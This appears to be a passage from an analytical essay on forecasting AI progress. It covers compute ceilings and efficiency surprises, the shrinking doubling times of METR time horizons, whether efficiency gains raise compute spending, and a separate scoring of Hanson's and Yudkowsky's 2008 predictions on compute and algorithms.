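If the ceiling applies to experiments as well as training, the far threshold, at 3.45, is 9.2 years away instead of 4.33. This assumes that β is 1, so that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many experiments as the one before, and that λ is set to match the projection's growth rates.

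| Case | Threshold at 3.45 |
|---|---|
| No surprise | 9.2 years |
| Training and experimental compute 0.6 higher, same ceiling | 8.4 years |
| Efficiency 0.6 higher because of one early discovery | 9.0 years |
| Efficiency 0.6 higher because each experiment yields four times as much | 3.3 years |

A compute surprise now helps a little even without a higher ceiling, because the lab can run more experiments in the meantime. The early discovery helps even less, since the lab still has to do nearly all the later research. More productive research is worth almost six years. A forecaster has to decide whether an efficiency surprise is an early discovery or more productive research before applying the earlier result that efficiency surprises matter more in the long run.

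Whitfill and colleagues derived their proportional rule from the premises that time horizons and total research compute have both grown at constant rates. METR (2026) put the doubling time of time horizons for 2019–2025 at 196 days, which supported the premise about time horizons at the time. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed the doubling time shrinking, to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

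Time horizons are therefore growing about 1.8 times as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025. For the proportional rule to hold, compute growth would have had to rise from about 5× a year to 18×. Nothing suggests that it did. OpenAI's fleet of chips grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, and its 2026 budget implies about the same growth that year.

Measurement error probably doesn't explain the difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Individual time horizons changed a lot, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. METR may have recruited more-skilled people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

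The premise of constant growth has failed, and something other than the growth of compute has sped up progress. Reasoning training may have changed how much a given amount of effective compute adds to the time horizon. AI may also be doing research work that the main model leaves out. Whitfill and colleagues consider human labor in an appendix, with staff growing 1.6× a year. By their figures, labor would have to grow roughly 30× a year to explain progress 1.8 times as fast with compute still growing fivefold. That rate is implausible for human staff, but a twelvefold speedup of a growing workforce within a year would come fairly close to it.

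Slower compute growth may still delay capability milestones, as the model predicts, but only later ones. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows around 2028, to project that a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current doubling time, they would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in September 2027, before the slowdown begins.

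### When efficiency raises spending

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that more efficient training would increase demand for chips, contrary to what many investors assumed after DeepSeek-R1's release. Better methods make very large training runs more attractive because labs can expect more from them. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use these services in place of other things, including human labor. If customers shift enough of their spending to AI, total spending on compute rises even though each task needs less of it.

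Over the past decade, compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while efficiency improved quickly, which fits this argument. But excitement about AI could have raised both, so the trend doesn't show how much of the spending came from better methods. Cheaper technology doesn't always raise spending, either. Spending on computing equipment reached about 1% of US GDP by 2000 and then declined as a share of the economy, although computers kept getting cheaper. Demand for chatbots may also stop growing at some point, even if they keep getting cheaper.

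Epoch AI argues that AI could take over a large part of human work. US workers receive about 60% of GDP, while all computing hardware accounted for about 0.6%, so hardware spending could in principle grow a hundredfold if AI replaced those workers. That seems right as an upper limit, but it depends on AI being able to do the work. An unexpected advance that makes existing chatbots cheaper raises the limit much less than one that lets AI do a new kind of job.

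If an efficiency surprise of 0.6 also leads investors to raise the compute ceiling by 0.3, the projection reaches the far threshold in 2.6 years instead of 3.0. If the lab instead uses its better methods to save money, and the ceiling falls by 0.6, the threshold arrives in 4.33 years, the same as without the efficiency surprise. The market's reaction to DeepSeek makes sense only if most labs would choose to save money, but their budgets since then suggest that they didn't.

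### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky separately

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would approach and pass human ability. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, so that a small team might get far ahead of everyone else without unusual amounts of hardware. Hanson expected progress to come from many smaller improvements and from growing resources across the economy.

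Hanson did better on compute. The 300,000-fold increase in compute that OpenAI reported for the years after 2012 would have astonished someone who believed Yudkowsky but been less of a surprise to someone who believed Hanson. The result for algorithms is more mixed. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a large gain but much smaller than the growth in compute. Yet a single invention, the transformer, seems to account for much of the later progress in language models, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Still, the transformer needed enormous amounts of compute to show its full advantage, and rival labs adopted it within a few years.

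Combining these results into a single verdict on who was right about AI progress would lose most of what a forecaster could learn from them. Hanson's record on compute is a reason to trust his view of how much companies will spend, but not his view of how efficient their next method will be. Neither of them gave probabilities for compute, or for capability at a given level of compute, so even the separate scores depend on how one interprets their old blog posts.
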